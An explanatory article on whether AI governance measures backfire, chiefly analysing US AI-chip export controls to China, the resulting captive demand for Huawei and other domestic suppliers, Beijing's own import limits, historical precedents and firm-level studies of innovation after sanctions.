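# How AI governance interventions can backfire: export controls, safety rules, liability and unverifiable commitments

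## What it means for an AI policy to backfire

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) to make it safer or to keep it from rivals, and companies and foreign states change their behaviour in response. A policy backfires when those responses leave its goal further away than it would have been without the policy. The best-known dispute over this concerns US limits on selling AI chips to China. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips. In *I take full responsibility*, a statement to members of Congress dated 1 December 2026, he argued that such limits can give the Chinese company Huawei "a protected home market to build scale". Chris Miller argued in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, an opinion article from about the same time, that the limits look prescient and that Huawei's 2027 output will have only 4 percent of the total computing capability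 of Nvidia's.

An export control can hold a rival back and spur it on at the same time. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*, reported both effects after Washington tightened its rules in November 2026. Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, while China pushed harder for self-reliance. Whether the policy has backfired depends on which effect is larger.

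### The net-effect test

A side cost is harm to some other goal while the policy still serves its own. American chipmakers have lost substantial revenue from China, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, an article from a Washington think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. If the aim is to limit China's computing power, that loss is a side cost, however painful. An offset is a response that cancels part of a policy's direct effect without reversing it, as when smugglers replace a tenth of the chips that a ban stops. Backfire requires a response bigger than the direct effect. A simple subtraction separates the cases:

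net effect = direct effect − induced response

The direct effect is what the policy would achieve if everyone obeyed it and otherwise carried on as before. The induced response is how much people's reactions reduce that effect, measured in the same unit. If the direct effect minus the induced response is positive, the policy works, though perhaps less well than its authors hoped; if it is negative, the policy backfires. This calculation is meaningful only once someone has specified the policy's aim, the alternative policy for comparison and the period.

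An invented example shows how much the period matters. A country bans chip sales to a rival so that the rival obtains fewer chips each year. All chips are equally powerful, and nobody smuggles.

| Thousands of chips a year | Year 2 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Imports without the ban | 100 | 200 |
| Home-made chips without the ban | 10 | 40 |
| Home-made chips with the ban | 30 | 280 |
| Direct effect (imports stopped) | 100 | 200 |
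| Induced response (extra home-made chips) | 20 | 240 |
| Net effect | +80 | −40 |

In year 2 the ban is succeeding, because the rival has 30,000 new chips instead of 110,000. By year 10 the rival's factories have grown under the ban and make 280,000 chips, more than the 240,000 it would have had from all sources without the ban, so the ban has backfired. But suppose the ban's reduction in the rival's chip supply shrinks by 15,000 chips a year. The ban then starts to increase that supply in year 8, yet over the decade the rival still gets 275,000 fewer chips than it would have without the ban. Someone who thinks the early years of AI development will be decisive could accept every figure in the table and still favour the ban.

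The choice of alternative can also reverse the answer. The table assumes that without the ban the rival would have made only 40,000 chips of its own in year 10. If it had already decided to build an industry and would have made 150,000 anyway, the ban induced only 130,000 of the 280,000, and the net effect in year 10 becomes +70,000. This matters for China. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that the Chinese government adopted a national plan in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. But the same report notes that Chinese policy restricts foreign firms' access to the market as domestic firms catch up. If the rival in the example would have cut its imports to 50,000 by year 10 anyway, the ban stops only 50,000 chips, and the net effect drops to −80,000. Evidence that China always wanted self-reliance therefore lowers the estimates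 of both the chips the ban stops and the chips it induces.

The alternative to a set of controls can be looser controls as well as no controls. Huang accepts in his statement that national security must set boundaries and that the government should not permit every sale, so he is comparing tighter controls with looser ones.

Whether a policy backfires also depends on the aim it is judged against. The Congressional Research Service lists several aims for the chip controls, among them restricting China's access to advanced computing, slowing its effort to build a self-sufficient chip industry and sustaining American leadership. A policy can succeed on the first and backfire on the second. Lost sales are a side cost when the controls are judged by the first aim, but part of the induced response when they are judged by the third, because revenue pays for research, as CSIS points out. Much of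 the disagreement between Huang and Miller comes from this difference in aims. Miller is concerned with how much computing power China will have next year, and Huang with whose technology the world's AI will run on, over a period his statement doesn't specify.

### Four policy tools

**Export controls** forbid the sale of listed goods or technology abroad, or to named buyers, without a government licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the licences, and an exporter's chances depend heavily on whether the bureau starts from a "presumption of denial" or weighs each application case by case. Some controls target buyers through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that can receive specified items only under a licence. The bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), updated in November 2025, say the list began in 1997 over fears about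 weapons of mass destruction and that presumption of denial is its most common licensing policy. Other controls target products by their performance. In January, the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 on "total processing performance", a measure of raw calculating power, and stay below a limit on memory speed. The exporter may also ship to China no more than half as many chips as it ships to American customers. In November 2026 the bureau extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the new threshold at 12 million points of processing performance per Chinese customer,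 or about 570 chips at the 21,000 limit.

**Safety requirements** are legal duties on companies that develop AI, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, publishing a safety plan, protecting the model from theft or reporting serious incidents. Legislators usually limit these duties to frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) by setting a threshold, which can be based on a company's revenue or the amount of computation used to train a model. Thresholds matter for backfire because they give companies a reason to stay just below them, and because the cost of complying may affect a firm of fifty people differently from one of five thousand.

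**Liability** makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. Under a negligence rule, the injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. Liability deters harm because developers expect to pay for it. If a developer sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 billion of damage and expects a court to make it pay in full, its expected cost is $1 million, so a precaution that removes the danger for less than that is worth buying. To avoid the expected cost, the developer might instead drop the product or leave the risky step to a company with little money to lose.

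**Commitments** are promises about future conduct. An AI company may pledge to hold back a model that fails certain safety tests, and states may agree to limit a military use of AI or to warn one another of accidents. Many commitments are not legally binding. Their effect depends heavily on verification, meaning any way for outsiders to check that the promise is being kept. Without verification, a pledge can still change behaviour through reputation or habit, but outsiders may also relax their own precautions because they trust a promise that the other party is secretly breaking.

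### Compute and how to measure it

Chips have become the main target of export controls because modern AI requires an enormous amount of calculation. To train a model, a developer runs vast amounts of text or other data through it and adjusts billions of internal numbers after each batch. AI chips carry out many of these calculations in parallel. People in the field call the processing power available for training and running models *compute*. A developer short of compute must train smaller models or wait longer, and can serve fewer customers. Miller counts privileged access to chips as one important reason for the lead of American AI companies. Unlike published ideas, chips are also physical objects that customs officers can stop, though CSIS warns that they are far easier to conceal than the heavy machines that make them.

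Since chips differ greatly in power, a plain count of them misleads. Analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, sets out the method:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

Google's TPUv7, for example, can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, cautions that H100-equivalents leave out memory and software, both of which affect how useful a chip is in practice. The measure may therefore overstate how useful a newcomer's chips are if they calculate quickly but have less memory or poorer software.

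ChinaTalk estimated China's total at roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Two of its analysts independently reached nearly the same figure, one by counting chips by source and the other by working back from what China's models would need. Even so, ChinaTalk trusts the number only to within a factor of ten. By comparison, Epoch AI calculates that the American company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026.

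The total also keeps growing. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, or more than sixfold over two years. A country under export controls can therefore double its compute and still fall behind. Growth in Chinese compute does not by itself show that the controls have failed, because that depends on how much China would have had without them.

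Nobody can observe that alternative, so researchers have to estimate it. One common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in a similar, unaffected group. Suppose Chinese firms file an average of 40 patents a year before the United States puts them on the Entity List and 70 afterwards, while similar unlisted firms go from 40 to 60. The estimated effect of listing is (70 − 40) − (60 − 40), or 10 patents a year. Comparing only the listed firms before and after would give an estimate of 30.

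The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the policy. Checking earlier years can make this assumption more or less believable but cannot prove it. The method can also give a wrong estimate if the policy affects the comparison group. If Beijing responds to the Entity List by subsidizing every chip firm, listed or not, the unlisted firms' 20 extra patents already include part of the response, and the estimate of 10 is too low. The controls also target the capability of a whole country, which patents per firm do not directly measure.

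### Grades of evidence and interested parties

A response to a policy is *documented* when somebody has measured it, either in AI or in a close precedent such as export controls on another technology. It is *plausible* when the mechanism is coherent but nobody has yet measured the response. The CSIS article has examples of both. The reported case of Huawei using shell companies to obtain about 2 million pieces of AI processors from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, is documented. The article's warning that China's subsidised research could leapfrog current technology is plausible. A documented response may still be only an offset. The 2 million pieces show large-scale evasion, but we would need to know how many chips the controls stopped before calling it more than an offset.

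Most people who argue about backfire have something to gain from the answer. Nvidia sells chips, and Miller argues that it also does better in a world with many AI developers, including Chinese ones, because a few dominant American companies could bargain harder with it. Supporters of controls have interests too. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, Milton Mueller argues that the controls are creating the rival Washington fears, and that leading AI companies push for them because they want protection from competition. Officials who designed a policy have a reputational interest in its success.

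Safety rules are also suspected of backfiring. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025) concludes that the claim that a country must loosen oversight of AI to stay ahead of its rivals persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story. Abiri argues that deregulation in the name of security would itself backfire because the resulting lead would be brief, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure supports the point about short leads but is little evidence of how much safety rules slow a developer down, which Abiri has to argue separately.

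People with an interest in a policy can still make true claims about it, but their interest makes independent measurement more valuable, and there is little of it for the chip controls. ChinaTalk names rented computing power and smuggling as the two largest sources of uncertainty in its estimate. Both are ways around the controls, so the least certain part of the estimate is the part needed to judge how much of the controls' direct effect remains.

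## How chip export controls create a market for domestic chips

Chinese chipmakers had generous state funding for years before they had many willing customers. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that American and allied controls gave them those customers. Chinese companies that preferred foreign chips now have to plan for losing them, so they order from domestic suppliers. This is *captive demand*, meaning sales a supplier makes because its customers cannot rely on anyone else. If captive demand builds an industry that subsidies could not, the controls undermine one of their aims, which is to slow China's progress towards making its own chips.

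### The American controls, 2019 to 2026

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. Huawei sold phones as well as telecoms equipment, and in late 2018 only Huawei and Apple sold phones with 7-nanometre processors (the figure labels a manufacturing generation, and smaller means newer). According to CSIS's 2023 study *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, the listing fell short because American companies made many of their chips outside the United States, where the rule did not apply, and Huawei could still design chips with American software and pay foreign factories to make them. Industry sources told CSIS that American suppliers were losing revenue because Huawei was replacing their chips with its own designs.

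In May 2020 the United States barred foreign factories from using American technology to make chips that Huawei had designed, and in August it extended the ban to all chips made with American technology and sold to Huawei. The company's revenue fell 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021. Early in 2023 it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, compared with 240 million in 2019. In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre processor that it had designed and that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had manufactured. CSIS called this a legitimate breakthrough but said it still depended on American machines and most likely on pirated American design software.

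The October 2022 rules restricted exports of powerful AI chips, and of equipment for making advanced chips, to all of China. They were meant to push Chinese factories back to technology older than 14 nanometres. Nvidia designed slower chips for Chinese buyers, the A800 and H800, but a second set of rules blocked those too in October 2023. Nvidia then offered a weaker chip, the H20. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer.

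In December 2025 Donald Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200 to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. The chip has roughly six times the H20's performance. By mid-May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Jeffrey Kessler, the US export controls chief, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Sales then picked up. In the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related licensed chips to Chinese customers, about 2 percent of its revenue. On 17 November, a day after Washington moved to restrict Chinese use of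 overseas data centres, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* records that Colette Kress, who was briefly standing in for Huang as chief executive, gave no reason.

### Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips

For most of this last period, the Chinese government itself kept the chips out. In July 2025, as the US government was allowing H20 sales to resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors", hidden features that would give an outsider access to the chip. State media called the H20 unsafe and outdated, and the authorities barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips. By about August, H20 sales had effectively stopped.

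China treated the H200 similarly. In January 2026, the week Washington formally cleared the chip, Chinese customs told shipping agents that it could not enter the country, and officials warned technology companies to buy it only when strictly necessary. TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), which summarises Reuters' reporting, quotes a source calling the instruction "basically a ban for now". Beijing gave no explanation, and Reuters' sources could not tell whether it wanted to protect domestic chipmakers or gain leverage in talks with Washington.

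On 15 May, during Trump's state visit, Chinese customs officials reportedly banned another product, the RTX 5090D V2, a graphics card that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American rules. It was meant for gamers, but AI developers had been using it as a substitute for better chips. Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town* reports the ban, citing the Financial Times.

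Even a willing buyer with an American licence could be unable to meet both governments' conditions. Washington required Chinese customers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. In the summer, China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, began to approve purchases one at a time, and ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips. In January, the two companies and Alibaba had approval to buy more than 400,000.

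By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The $2.4 billion in sales recorded that quarter would cover fewer than 90,000 chips at TradingPedia's price of $27,000 each, so most of the Hong Kong stock cannot have come from those sales.

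### How fear of a cutoff turns into orders

A Chinese company choosing between a good foreign chip and a weaker domestic one has to weigh a certain loss now against a possible loss later. It gains by ordering at home when

p × L > G

Here *p* is the chance that the buyer will lose access to foreign chips, *L* is the damage it would then avoid by already having a domestic supplier, and *G* is what it gives up today by using the weaker product, after any discount. Suppose a cloud company loses $50 million by moving a tenth of its orders to a domestic supplier, and a cutoff would cost it $1 billion more if it had no such supplier. The switch is worthwhile if the company thinks the chance of a cutoff is above 5 percent.

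Subsidies affect *G* by making the domestic chip cheaper, but they don't change *p*. Before 2018 a Chinese buyer had little reason to think that American companies would stop selling to it, so the discount had to cover almost the whole difference in quality. The record fits this account. Since 2014 China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into its chip industry. It aimed to meet 70 percent of domestic demand by the end of 2025 but reached about 30 percent. Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment had only 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened, which CSIS attributes to weak customer demand. Factory managers did not want to risk a production line on an unproven machine when they could buy a better American or Japanese one.

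Huawei's losses after 2020 gave every large Chinese buyer a reason to revise *p* upwards. Some buyers had acted before then. Yangtze Memory, one of China's most advanced chipmakers, began removing American products from its supply chain in about 2019, around the time of Huawei's listing and well before the October 2022 rules disrupted its own plans. By 2021 it had more than 800 people working on this full-time. It formed partnerships with Chinese equipment makers as part of the effort.

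Such orders give a supplier revenue and, more importantly, experience with the problems customers encounter when they use its products. The AI company DeepSeek tuned its V4 model, released in April 2026, to run on Huawei's chips. Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with DeepSeek before the launch, and DeepSeek didn't give Nvidia or its American competitor AMD the same early access. This work helps Huawei because Nvidia's advantage rests partly on CUDA, the software most developers use to program AI chips, and a rival can improve its own alternative only if people use it. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip sales to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026 because of orders from Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and others.

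Feedback has not yet made Chinese chips as good as Nvidia's. DeepSeek repeatedly tried and failed to train R2, an earlier planned model, on Huawei's chips, then went back to Nvidia's. Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips for *inference* (running a finished model) but still prefer Nvidia's for training.

The Chinese government then makes the new demand harder to reverse. In 2024 its industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. That order and the ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres give domestic suppliers customers who will stay even if the US relaxes its controls. If a foreign company gets its licence back, as Nvidia did with the H200, its old customers may have rewritten their software for another chip or may need official permission to buy its chips.

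Huawei already cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand, and the price of its main model has reportedly risen by about 20 percent. Keeping another 100,000 Nvidia chips out of China therefore enlarges Huawei's market but adds little to its output this year. The larger market does make a new chip factory a safer investment, because the owner can expect to sell whatever it produces. But American controls also cover the machines the factory needs, which limits how fast Huawei can increase production.

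### How far Nvidia's share has fallen

Huang provided the most widely quoted figures. He told the Associated Press that Nvidia had "about 95% market share" before the controls shut it out of China, in an interview published in the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). He had already put the share at zero in October 2025, All About Industries reported. He did not define the market in either statement or say whether he was counting chips or money, and he was arguing against the controls both times.

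Three research firms give different estimates of the Chinese AI-chip market. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that Nvidia's share fell from 66 percent in 2024 to 40 percent in 2025, and predicts 8 percent for 2026. The market-research company IDC counts chips shipped. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* reports its results for 2025, and Baptista and Pan's *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* reports those for the first half of 2026. The Taiwanese research company TrendForce looks only at high-end AI chips and expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 90 percent of that market in 2026, up from 45 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

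| Source of figure | What it counts | Nvidia's share | Chinese suppliers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Not specified | About 95% before the controls, zero by October 2025 | Not given |
| Bernstein | Value of AI chip sales | 66% in 2024, 40% in 2025, 8% forecast for 2026 | About 58% in 2025 |
| IDC | Number of AI chips shipped | 55% in 2025, 34% in first half of 2026 | 41% in 2025, at least 47% in first half of 2026 |
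| TrendForce | High-end AI chips | Not given | 45% in 2025, nearly 90% forecast for 2026 |

The gap between Bernstein's and IDC's estimates is too large to come only from counting money instead of chips. Bernstein values Nvidia's Chinese sales in 2025 at about $8.2 billion, and IDC counts 2.2 million Nvidia chips. That works out to about $3,700 a chip, a fraction of the H200's price, while the same calculation for Huawei gives about $10,000. Either IDC includes many cheap Nvidia products or Bernstein misses some sales. Huang's figure of zero also conflicts with the 678,000 Nvidia chips that IDC counts in the first half of 2026. IDC did not specify which products these were or whether they included smuggled ones, so Huang may be right about Nvidia's official sales while Chinese companies keep installing its chips.

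In IDC's data, Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent from a year earlier, or by about 530,000 chips. Total shipments rose from about 1.9 million to 2 million, by a rough calculation from the growth rates that Baptista and Pan report, so all other suppliers together gained about 640,000. Huawei's shipments alone rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000. Nvidia's rivals therefore added more chips than Nvidia lost, but many of those chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, so they may not have replaced the lost computing power.

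CSIS estimates that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market for chipmaking equipment rose from 25 percent to 35 percent between 2024 and 2025. Their share has reached 40 percent in equipment for etching and thin-film deposition, two of the main steps in making a chip. CSIS thinks the gains probably reflect sales to factories making older kinds of chip, partly because the toolmaker Naura reportedly supplies 60 percent of certain furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. But industry experts told CSIS in 2023 that all Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10 percent of the types of advanced machine that a 7-nanometre factory needs.

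### How much of the shift the controls caused

China's drive for self-sufficiency predates these controls. The state set up its chip investment fund in 2014 and launched the industrial plan Made in China 2025 the following year, so domestic suppliers would have gained some ground even without the controls.

The timing still suggests that the controls played a substantial part in Chinese toolmakers' growth. Despite seven years of state support, these companies were still marginal in 2021, then more than doubled their market share within four years. According to CSIS, the controls on Huawei and on ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, turned self-sufficiency from an industrial goal into a national security priority. But over the same period, Beijing's spending rose, Chinese machines improved and the number of Chinese factories grew. American toolmakers also told CSIS that their sales in China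 were still rising, though by much less than they would have if Chinese customers had not been trying to replace them. No one has measured how the toolmakers' market would have developed without the controls.

For AI chips, 2026 offers a cleaner test of what buyers prefer, because Washington relaxed its rules. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200s by the turn of the year, TradingPedia reports, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. At $27,000 each, those orders come to $54 billion, more than two and a half times Bernstein's estimate of the entire Chinese AI chip market in 2025. Customers often order more than they need when they expect a shortage, so real demand was probably lower. Even so, after three years of controls, private companies still preferred Nvidia's better chips to domestic ones despite their fear of a cutoff, and it was Beijing's restrictions that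 kept them from going back to Nvidia.

Bernstein's forecasts give an idea of how much those restrictions mattered. In January 2026, the brokerage predicted that Nvidia would have 30 to 35 percent of the Chinese market that year if H200s could reach China and 8 percent if they could not, according to *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*, from the Russian technology site ServerNews. Huawei would have 45 to 48 percent with H200s in the market and 55 to 60 percent without them. Washington then issued licences and Beijing held up the chips, so Beijing accounts for most of the difference between the two forecasts. TrendForce's revisions also suggest that the restrictions mattered. In December 2025 it expected domestic suppliers to take about half of the high-end market in 2026, and by August it had raised that to nearly 90 percent. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for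 High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) credits government encouragement of domestic chips and improvements in Chinese manufacturing.

In Bernstein's more open scenario, Nvidia also ends up with about half of its 2024 share. Nvidia would therefore have lost some share even if Beijing had allowed H200 imports, although it would still have been selling a chip two generations behind its best.

It is harder to tell whether Beijing's restrictions are a response to the American controls. CSIS quotes a Chinese view that escaping the American "chokehold" matters more in the long run than any temporary advance. If that was the government's reason, the controls partly caused its import limits. But even without the controls, Beijing might have pushed Nvidia out as soon as Huawei could supply a tolerable substitute, perhaps some years later than it did. Both explanations predict that Beijing would tolerate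 Nvidia while domestic chips were poor and restrict it once they improved, as happened.

The answer matters less for the choice between tighter and looser controls today. The H200 episode suggests that allowing American companies to sell more chips would no longer win back much of the Chinese market, even though that is the natural remedy if export policy has "already largely backfired", as Huang said. Beijing now decides how many chips to let in.

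### Two precedents: satellites and encryption

American export controls have pushed customers towards foreign suppliers before. In March 1999, after investigations into American companies' dealings with Chinese rocket engineers, the United States began regulating commercial satellites as munitions, so even buyers in friendly countries faced State Department licensing. The Economist reported in *Earthbound* (2008) that American companies' average share of commercial satellite manufacturing had fallen from 83 percent before the change to 50 percent. European industry took advantage, and Thales Alenia Space marketed a satellite without American parts so that customers could launch it on Chinese rockets.

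How much of the fall the rule caused is disputed. Orders slumped after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, European manufacturers were already capable competitors, and a few contracts can shift market shares by many percentage points when only perhaps twenty large satellites are sold a year. Congress still accepted enough of the industry's case to let the president loosen the rule in 2013.

Encryption controls gave foreign programmers a similar opportunity. For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market software only with 40-bit keys, which were short enough for a well-equipped attacker to break by trying every key. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

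A count of products is weak evidence of sales, and estimates of the lost business varied enormously. In *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, the National Research Council (1996) gave only a minimum, a few hundred million dollars a year. American companies continued to dominate the world market for operating systems and browsers, and the US government relaxed most of the controls in 2000. A small team could write a competing encryption program in months, whereas Huawei needs factories full of machines that it cannot freely buy. But the Chinese government can direct purchases in one of the world's largest markets, an advantage those teams lacked.

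## What studies of firms find about innovation after export controls

More orders give a Chinese chipmaker money and experience, but they do not guarantee that it will develop better technology. Economists have looked for such progress in patent records and company accounts, and they disagree about whether export controls increase or reduce it. One team found that Chinese firms that lost access to American products applied for 41 percent more patents, while another found that firms on the Entity List applied for 10 percent fewer. Much of the disagreement arises because the two teams studied different rules and different kinds of firm. Both used data from before October 2022, when the United States began restricting AI chip exports to all of China.

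### The 2007 China Rule

In June 2007 the Commerce Department began to require licences for certain civilian products if an exporter knew, or should have known, that they were destined for military use in China. A July 2006 draft of this "China Rule" covered 77 categories of product. After public comments, officials considered how useful each category was to the military, how much of it American companies exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They dropped 18 categories, leaving 59.

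The dropped products make an unusually good comparison group because officials had seriously considered controlling them too. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese manufacturers that had imported any of the 59 controlled products before 2007 with manufacturers that had imported only the dropped ones. It uses difference-in-differences on about 10,400 firms between 2000 and 2013, and adjusts for local conditions and each firm's prior growth rate.

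The rule cut Chinese importers' purchases of the controlled products from the United States by 89.5 percent relative to the comparison firms. Their imports of these products from the whole world fell 55.4 percent, so most of the loss remained, although critics had predicted that Chinese buyers would turn to other countries. Many American exporters could not work out which customers had military ties, so they avoided risky sales altogether.

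The same importers' research spending rose 49.1 percent relative to the comparison firms, their patent applications rose 41.3 percent, and their number of active inventors rose 30.4 percent. Patents in technologies related to the controlled products rose 65.1 percent and patents in other fields rose 41.6 percent, so the firms seem to have done more than develop replacements for what they could no longer buy. Privately owned firms accounted for the increase, although the sample included too few state-owned firms to say much about them.

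Chinese suppliers of the controlled products responded more narrowly. Their patents related to those products rose 361 percent, while their other patents did not change by more than chance could easily explain. The percentage is large because these suppliers started with hardly any related patents. The increase was about 0.07 applications per supplier per year, or roughly 90 a year across all 1,321 suppliers in the sample.

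Another problem is that Liu and colleagues identified the suppliers from tax invoices, which were available only from 2014. A company that developed a controlled product after the rule, and won customers with it, would appear in the data as if it had always supplied them. Its new product would still be a response to the rule, but counting the company as an existing supplier would exaggerate how much existing suppliers changed.

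The results for importers are more robust, though some are more robust than others. When Liu and colleagues matched each importer with a very similar comparison firm, the rise in total patents remained significant but the rise in research spending did not. The reverse was true when they included only firms with data for every year. The increase in patents related to the controlled products was significant in both tests. Copying foreign technology does not seem to explain the increase, because the number of applications that Chinese examiners later approved also rose, and Chinese law bars patents on technology already known abroad.

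Blanding and Wen (2026), in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge*, present this research, which Wen helped carry out, as a warning that export controls "may backfire". The research paper is more cautious, leaving open whether the extra patents led to lasting gains in productivity and whether the controls were worthwhile overall. The firms' response can't be subtracted from the controls' direct effect, because the response is measured in patents and the direct effect in lost imports. The importers' sales fell 3.4 percent and their capital 5.7 percent relative to the comparison firms, so on average the additional research did not make up for the damage to their business.

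### Firms on the Entity List

Unlike the China Rule, which restricted particular products, the Entity List restricts particular buyers. Several teams have compared Chinese firms on the list with similar firms that were not on it.

Some studies find that firms innovate more after export controls. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* covers companies on China's stock exchanges from 2017 to 2022 and reports that those put on the list increased their patent applications and research effort, especially where competition was intense. Hu and co-authors (2024) followed firms from 2013 to 2022 and found that research spending rose as a share of firm size, but patents changed little or not at all.

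A firm's research intensity, its research spending divided by its total assets, can rise without any increase in research. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, examined spending and assets separately for companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. After blacklisting, research spending did not change significantly, while total assets fell by about 6 percent. If a firm keeps spending 100 million yuan on research while its assets shrink from 1,000 million to 940 million yuan, its research intensity rises from 10 to 10.6 percent. Hayakawa and Yang suspect that shrinking assets explain the increases in research intensity that others have found. However, their estimate of the fall in assets was no longer statistically significant when they used a different method.

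Hayakawa and Yang also found that government subsidies to blacklisted firms rose by about 23 percent, mainly for firms facing a presumption of denial. Firms with a better chance of getting a licence built up their inventories instead, probably in case the rules became stricter. Both responses could have sustained research that would otherwise have declined. But the study could follow firms for only about a year after they joined the list, which is a short time for a new research programme to show up in their accounts.

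Huawei is not listed on a stock exchange, so it is missing from their sample. Its research budget was already growing faster before it was blacklisted in 2019 than it did afterwards, so the later increases are not clear evidence of a response to the controls. The budget rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018, or about 19 percent a year, and then to 161.5 billion in 2022, or about 12 percent a year. Research took up a much larger share of Huawei's revenue from 2021 partly because its revenue had fallen.

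The clearest evidence of harm comes from a World Bank study, *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024). It identified 182 blacklisted Chinese firms in an international patent database and compared those blacklisted between 2013 and 2019 with firms in the same sector that had similar patent histories. Blacklisting reduced patent applications by 9.9 percent. The reduction was 14.0 percent when the study gave more weight to frequently cited patents, since citations are a common measure of quality.

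All of this decline came from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. Between 2002 and 2012, American collaborators contributed to about a third of the patents that Chinese applicants obtained through the main American, European and international systems. Firms with American partners worked with them less after being blacklisted. Blacklisted firms without American partners applied for more patents overall, apparently because more of them were patenting in a given year. Firms with the most earlier patents also had smaller declines than others.

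The Entity List may not explain all of the lost partnerships. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also discouraged scientific work with China. Cao and colleagues controlled for anything that affected a whole sector in a given year, but their estimate would still include some of the campaign's effect if it made American inventors especially nervous about blacklisted companies.

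Cao and colleagues then looked at firms that were not blacklisted but worked in related technologies. Patenting fell in fields that build on the blacklisted firms' inventions and rose modestly in upstream fields, whose inventions the blacklisted firms use. The rise resembles what happened after 2007, when Chinese suppliers of the controlled products began to patent more.

Investors also expected Chinese suppliers to benefit. Liu, Ruan and Zheng, in *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a 2025 conference poster, measured share prices from ten trading days before a blacklisting to ten days after. Shares in the blacklisted firms' Chinese suppliers rose 3.48 percent more than expected from the market's overall movement, while shares in their American suppliers did 2.93 percent worse than expected. This is good evidence that investors expected captive demand, but it doesn't show that the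 suppliers became more innovative. The poster also reports more patenting by the Chinese suppliers, led by state-owned firms, though those results are preliminary.

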